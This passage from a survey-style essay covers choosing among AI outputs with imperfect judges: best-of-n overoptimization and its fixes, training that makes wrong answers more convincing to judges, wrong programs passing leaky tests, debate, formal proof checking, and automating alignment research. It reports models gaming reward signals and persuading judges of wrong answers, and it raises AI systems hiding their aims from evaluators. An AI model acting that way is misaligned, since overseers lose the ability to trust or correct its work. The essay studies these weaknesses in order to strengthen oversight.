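To test this, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true scores for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. From about 50 samples onwards, tuned soft best-of-n gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies of 44 million parameters to select answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter generator. When the true reward rose and then fell as n grew, tuning found the peak and soft best-of-n stayed there at larger n. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting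 was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The method thus avoids the decline, but its best result in these tests only matched the peak that ordinary best-of-n could already reach.

### What a well-chosen n can achieve

Huang and colleagues, whose coverage bound applies to every selection method, also calculate how much best-of-n itself can lose. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1. With C as their coverage coefficient, which is larger when good answers are rarer, and ε² as the selector's average squared error, the loss compared with the target distribution is at most on the order of

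$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before. If the selector makes errors only on the answers it favours, the average squared error over chosen answers can be n times the average over all the answers the model generates.

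For example, take C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the logarithm and constant factors. With 100 samples, each term is 0.1. With 10,000 samples, the first term falls to 0.001 but the second rises to 1, so the guarantee is worthless. The best that any method could guarantee here is about √(C · ε²), or 0.03. Best-of-n can't always reach that figure, even with the best n, because an n large enough to include good answers can also expose the system to the selector's worst errors.

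An important exception is when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee, because the target distribution (the generator's own distribution restricted to right answers) raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor. Best-of-n falls short when quality comes in degrees and the target favours a few excellent answers much more strongly than the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest that grading whole proofs, instead of final answers alone, may be such a case.

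### Limiting how much the top score counts

To do better, Huang and colleagues separate the number of samples from the strictness of the choice. Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, aims to return each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \cdot \max\left\{0, \frac{\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where π is the generator's distribution and r̂ is the selector's score. Answers that score below a cutoff λ get no weight, and the weight of the others grows in a straight line with their score. The system first uses a batch of samples to find the cutoff at which the average weight is 1. It then goes through samples one by one, keeping each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it keeps.

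Suppose a generator writes four kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With β = 0.25, the cutoff is about 0.43, and the method returns them 0%, 7%, 37% and 57% of the time. Best-of-n with many samples would almost always return the answer scoring 1, which is a serious problem if that score is wrong. A larger β spreads the choice more widely. For any fixed β, the method can raise an answer's probability only by a limited factor, however many samples it draws.

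Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, the method's loss matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, extra samples may lower performance, but not below a guaranteed level. The right β depends on C and ε, which users seldom know.

They tested the method on GSM8K and other tasks. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n first raised accuracy and then lowered it as the number of samples grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not decline. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample when Phi-3-Mini, a small model, wrote the answers. Best-of-n used 8,192 samples, the upper limit for the pessimistic method.

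| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With OASST as the reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n did worse than a random pick. Independent errors can't produce that result, so OASST's highest scores must have favoured wrong answers. Pessimism removed the harm, but its gain of 0.9% was within the margin of error. Using a better reward model raised accuracy far more than changing the selection method did.

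The comparison also favours pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at a very large value. Block, one of Huang's co-authors, later acknowledged in work with others that pessimism mostly failed to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Huang and colleagues' method limits every high-scoring answer alike, whether or not its score is trustworthy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the untrustworthy scores instead. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. They train a small second network to predict those numbers for typical answers from the generator. The network predicts well for answers like those in its training and badly for unusual ones, so the size of its prediction error, α, measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system then picks the answer with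 the highest adjusted score:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

They call this method "caution". They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and OASST as the reward model, and trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best number of samples and at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward model: peak | At 512 | Reward model with caution: peak | At 512 | Caution alone: peak | At 512 |
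|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by about three points and nearly stopped the decline. It can do this because it adds information that the score lacks, whereas pessimism and soft best-of-n only change how much the system trusts the score. On the two harder benchmarks, however, the reward model made the choice worse, and the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model led the system to a right answer less than 2% of the time.

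The method assumes that misleading scores go to unfamiliar answers and that good answers look familiar. The first assumption fails if the generator often makes a persuasive mistake, because the second network will have learned to treat it as typical. The second is doubtful on very hard problems, where a correct answer that appears once in 10,000 samples may be unusual because it is right. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 1,000 is long, wrong and in the wrong format, while adding caution selects a short, correct one in the requested format.

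A second network that predicted the reward model's numbers more accurately was worse at selecting answers, probably because it was also accurate on unusual answers. When the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%.

### Judging the choice by how often it wins

How well best-of-n performs also depends on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average quality is an artificial measure when people can only say which of two answers they prefer. They instead use the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer is better than a fresh sample from the generator, with ties counting half. They also measure the selector's error by how often it puts two of the generator's answers in the wrong order.

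On these terms, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method could give. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse. The two papers are consistent because the cases where best-of-n does badly on average quality involve rare answers of extreme quality, which hardly affect a win rate.

Win rate is a sensible measure for chat or creative writing, but it is less suitable when a bad choice could do great harm. If the selected plan is slightly better than a typical one 99% of the time and disastrous the other 1%, the win rate is still 99%, though people overseeing a highly capable system would care about the disasters.

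Best-of-n still overoptimizes under this measure when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant. It draws many samples and picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of them, for example the top 10% when M is 10. Drawing more samples makes the cutoff more precise but doesn't raise it, so the choice doesn't get worse. They expect the variant to otherwise perform much like well-tuned best-of-n, though someone still has to choose M.

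In the example of the tricks, with many samples, a random pick from the top 10% would be right 98% of the time, slightly better than best-of-n at its peak of 97%. A random pick from the top 1% would be right only 80% of the time, because tricks make up a fifth of that group.

If right answers were rarer than tricks, no level of strictness would make the choice reliable. Suppose only one sample in 1,000 is right. Best-of-n would be right at most about 15% of the time, with roughly 400 samples. Picking from the top 0.3% would be right a third of the time, because that group contains two tricks for every right answer. Doing better would require another way to tell right answers from tricks.

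### Choosing how strict to be

Every method here has a strictness setting (n, λ, β or M), and choosing it well requires some access to the true reward. You can't tell from the selector's own score where quality peaks, because the score keeps rising as quality falls. HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample of answers. Huang and colleagues used known answers to pick the best β. Yu and colleagues found that caution worked best on GSM8K with a fairly strong penalty, but they could establish this only by checking accuracy.

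A developer could run a modest check by having an expert judge 400 of the answers that best-of-n returns at each of 10, 100 and 1,000 samples. That would usually reveal a drop of eight points, about the size of the drop on GSM8K, but not a drop of two. Huang and colleagues note that the best setting may vary between prompts, so a setting that works on average could still be too strict for some.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a judge model for this check when that model would take too much compute to run on every answer. The tuning then finds the n at which the stronger model's score peaks. If both the stronger and weaker models overrate the same kinds of bad answers, that score will keep rising as true quality falls, and the developer will choose too large an n.

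Without a trustworthy judge, a developer can still limit the harm by keeping n small, since best-of-n makes bad answers at most n times as common. But the same limit applies to good answers, so when those are rare, keeping n small gives up most of the gain a reliable selector could have provided.

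## Tasks on which the judge cannot recognise a good answer

Choosing strictness carefully can stop selection from doing harm, but it can't help a judge who can't recognise a good answer. Suppose a committee reviews research plans from an AI system that knows the subject far better than its members do, and half of the plans are sound. How much the committee gains by choosing among them depends on how its opinions correlate with the plans' soundness.

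If half the plans are sound and the judge approves sound and flawed plans at the same rate, an approved plan is sound 50% of the time, the same as a plan picked at random. Under the ceiling formula for accept-or-reject selectors, generating more plans doesn't change that. Wentworth's shoppers have the same problem with defects they can't see.

If the committee prefers flawed plans, choosing makes the results worse. Suppose the flaws are oversimplifications that make a plan easier to follow, so the committee approves 90% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones. Then only 40% of the approved plans are sound, compared with half of all plans. Of the rejected plans, 80% are sound, so a committee that knew about its bias could reverse its verdicts. But the approval rate wouldn't reveal the bias, because a better committee that approved 90% of the sound plans and 60% of the flawed ones would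 also approve 75% of all plans.

The committee's weakness matters less if the task has an outside check, such as an experiment, a test suite or a proof checker. A failed experiment can rule out a plan that every member liked. The members still have to decide what to test and what result would count as failure.

Nobody can measure how often judges are wrong on a superhuman task, because that would require knowing the right answers. Researchers instead use problems with an answer key that only they can see, typically having a small model judge a larger model's answers. But somebody could already solve or check these problems. The researchers can also try several ways of helping the judge and see which one works, while people overseeing a superhuman system could not. If a method fails on school mathematics, it is therefore unlikely to work on harder tasks, but success is much weaker evidence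 that it will.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on the approval of a judge that had no answer key. (This is not the Zhou who led the work on weak-to-strong search or the Zhou who led the comparison of 15 models.) The model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and then judged them itself. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zhou also had the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many mistakes to study.

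On 1,319 new problems, the judge accepted 72% of the model's answers before training and 94% afterwards, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20%. The model's wrong answers had become more persuasive. In one run, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. These figures imply that an accepted answer was right about 28% of the time before training and 21% afterwards, close to the 20% expected if the judge had accepted answers at random.

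This was training rather than selection, so it could make persuasive mistakes far more common than best-of-n could. But Zhou found a similar gap between approval and accuracy without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each programming problem and chose the one it rated highest. Selection raised the model's approval rate from 47% for single programs to about 88% for the chosen ones, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

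How far approval can exceed accuracy depends on how often the generator is wrong. With p as the generator's accuracy, τ as the judge's true-positive rate and f as its false-positive rate,

$$\text{approval rate} - p = (1-p)f - p(1-\tau) \le 1-p$$

When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the difference afterwards was only about 9 points. A judge's approval is therefore most misleading on tasks the generator can barely do, where most of its answers are wrong.

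Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. After training, Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the wrong answers, up from 76%, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77%, up from 57%. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if judges from three model families all approved it. Averaged over three runs, this rule accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Weaver's method of combining many judges depends on their making different mistakes, but these judges all seemed to respond to the same signs of plausibility.

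### A judge that answers first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it uses the candidate's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even with the candidate's answer still in view. It accepted 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject the candidate's if unsure.

The reason is simple if the judge works independently and accepts only an exact match. It then accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate:

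$$f \le 1 - s$$

Here s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the generator got wrong. The judge in this experiment solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit on the acceptance rate is about 7%. The 72% acceptance rate without the commitment shows that the judge was relying on the answer it was shown.

By the same formula, answering first gives little protection when the judge is weak. If the judge solves only 20% of the problems, the limit is 80%. On the programming problems, answering first narrowed the gap between approval and accuracy from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 points to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

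Even when the limit is low, a judge that accepts only exact matches can never approve an answer it didn't find itself, so it loses the advantage optimists count on, that judging is easier than producing. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve nearly every problem and Zhou had deliberately handicapped the generator, which is almost the reverse of a weak judge paired with a strong generator. If the judge answers first, a persuasive answer can't sway a capable judge, but this doesn't help an incapable one recognise a good answer.

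### Wrong programs that strong models write

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies wrong programs that pass their tests. In the main experiment, whose analysis was fixed in advance, Zhang trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on MBPP programming tasks. Some runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing roughly a hundred extra ones. With the first model, the weak tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 points but barely affected ability on new tasks.

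Zhang then examined all 2,821 of that model's programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only about 48% were verifiably wrong, and some of the others were correct. Studies that treat the larger test collections as ground truth, as Stroebl and colleagues' does, may therefore overstate how often wrong programs pass the original tests.

A follow-up tested whether leading models could spot such programs by reading the code without running it. Zhang scored each model by AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On code from two of the small models, GPT-5.6 scored about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. Ranking the programs by length alone would have scored 0.63 to 0.67.

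The readers did much worse on wrong programs from leading models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on its own programs and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.64 on its own, compared with 0.79 on a small model's. When the two read each other's code, the scores stayed between 0.59 and 0.64. The programs themselves therefore seem to cause the difficulty, rather than the models' leniency towards their own work, though Zhang's test for such leniency was inconclusive.

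Zhang calls this follow-up exploratory and warns against generalising from two models and one benchmark. The strong and weak models' programs came from different pools, so the drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the writer's strength on the reader. About four-fifths of the leading models' wrong programs also had no right program for the same task to compare them with, so the readers may have been recognising tasks with poor tests rather than faults in particular programs. Best-of-n depends on telling right from wrong among answers to the same task, and the study doesn't show that the readers could do this.

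The scores fit the earlier finding that selectors miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes. Zhang notes that if the pattern holds, the strongest models will make the errors that are hardest to detect, and there will be no stronger reader to check them. Zhang suggests using readers with different weaknesses and relying where possible on checks that require no judgment.

### Debate

In a debate, one AI system argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. Leike and Christiano argue that a judge who couldn't find a flaw may be able to confirm it once somebody else points it out.

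*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince the judge. Weaker models stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed on tasks where the debaters had no extra information, such as mathematics and programming. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from giving the judge missing information, which wouldn't help a committee that has the whole plan but can't follow it.

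Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied that harder case with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The judge saw the whole problem and the strong model's answer. In consultancy, the strong model also defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The measure of success, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

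| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
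| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, with false-positive rates 7 to 10 points lower, and rejected about as many right answers as before. The gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy did better.

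Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe one success in detail. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program declared the task impossible only when s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. For n = 3, the subtrees then have sizes 3, 1 and 1, so the smallest total is 5, but the program would treat s = 3 as possible. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

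In a failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain.

In all five pairings, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate failed in two of them, so this gap alone doesn't predict whether debate will help. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic appeared. Since the two conditions always held or failed together, these five pairings can't show whether either would be enough on its own. Further rounds of argument added no benefit beyond the critic's first message.

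Debate can help a judge recognise a good answer. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone, but it could check a specific objection to a stronger model's solution. When a critic approves an answer, the judge has no objection to check, and the critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. A critic that is a copy of the generator may overlook the same errors. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own accuracy, so the critic's ability largely determined how well the judge did.

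On a superhuman task, people would be trusting the critic to find the flaws that matter. Elasky and colleagues advise comparing the critic with the judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, but people overseeing superhuman work might not have such a set. The researchers chose programming and logic because they could check the results, and they don't claim the method will work for research plans.

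Even mathematics caused trouble, because in pilot debates on olympiad problems, models often reached the right final answer through illogical steps. Exposing a bad step therefore didn't show that the answer was wrong. The earlier hand checks of models' reasoning, on easier problems, had rarely found right answers reached this way.

### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean checks mechanically whether each step is valid, so it can select reliably among proofs that no person understands, however capable the generator is.

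OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results shows what happens with and without such a check. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. A day after the release, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, one because its argument contained a sign error and two because they relied on that argument.

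Readers have to check the rest themselves. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Even experts like these cannot check all the manuscripts quickly.

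Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a theorem about all numbers with two properties, and a mistake in the formal version makes the properties contradictory. No number has both, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean will accept a short proof of it. The judge no longer has to follow the proof, but someone who knows both the subject and Lean still has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than following the proof.

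The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal version in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, the result could be correct while the paper that people read remained unchecked.

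The risk is greater when the generator also writes the formal version. For ten earlier results, OpenAI said that the model formalised each argument after finding it (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People can reduce this risk by agreeing on the formal statement before the model starts work, so that the statement can't change into something easier to prove.

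*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to the actions of AI agents. A language model turns the user's instructions into formal rules and extracts facts from the record of the agent's actions, and a logic solver then checks the facts against the rules. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by 72-billion-parameter agents. However, the reference labels in these tests came from a majority vote of three leading models, so the figure measures agreement with stronger judges.

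The paper's own example shows how translation into formal rules can go wrong. A user booking a trip says that the hotel stay must start on the day the flight arrives, but the formal rule requires only that it start on or after that day. The rule correctly rejects a stay that starts one day early, but it would also accept one that starts four days late. The solver's logic would be correct in both cases. On a task like this, formal checking means trusting whatever writes the rules and extracts the facts, which here is a language model.

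### Alignment research with and without an outside check

Few research plans can be stated as theorems. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, progress shows in a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, researchers interpret experiments and sometimes check mathematics, and he thinks people have a good record of judging such work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only evaluate work by thinking and arguing about it, and their disagreements often last.

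He thinks alignment research falls into all three categories. Developers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks, though overoptimization can make any fixed measure misleading. Experiments on the inner workings of models resemble normal science. Work on overall strategies, or on threats that nobody can yet test, is conceptual, and he worries about it most.

Carlsmith therefore proposes to automate experimental research first, where outside checks are strongest, and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. AI systems could, for example, run many experiments on debate or on detecting deception from a model's internal activity. But he acknowledges that experiments on evaluating conceptual work are harder to score because people seldom agree on the right answers. Present experiments are only stand-ins for the same reason.

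He also lowers the standard that judges have to meet, because AI systems need only match top human experts to replace human researchers, and people already judge work at that level. He thinks this is substantially easier than judging superhuman work, and he leaves open how far help from AI could extend people's judgment. One of his concerns is that a large team of ordinary online workers seems poorly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might be in a similar position when judging superhuman work in their field.

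Judging expert-level work from an AI system may be harder than judging a colleague's. Researchers usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, and they consider it alongside the work itself. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. For an AI system, it would mean studying whether good behaviour on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks that they can't. If it does, people could rely on work they can't fully assess, but their trust would depend on the evidence for this, which a system hiding its aims could distort.

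The experimental approach also ends with conceptual judgment. Carlsmith accepts that the case for trusting a new AI system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many experimental results into one estimate of risk. Experiments can test many of the separate claims, but Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected mistakes in combining them.
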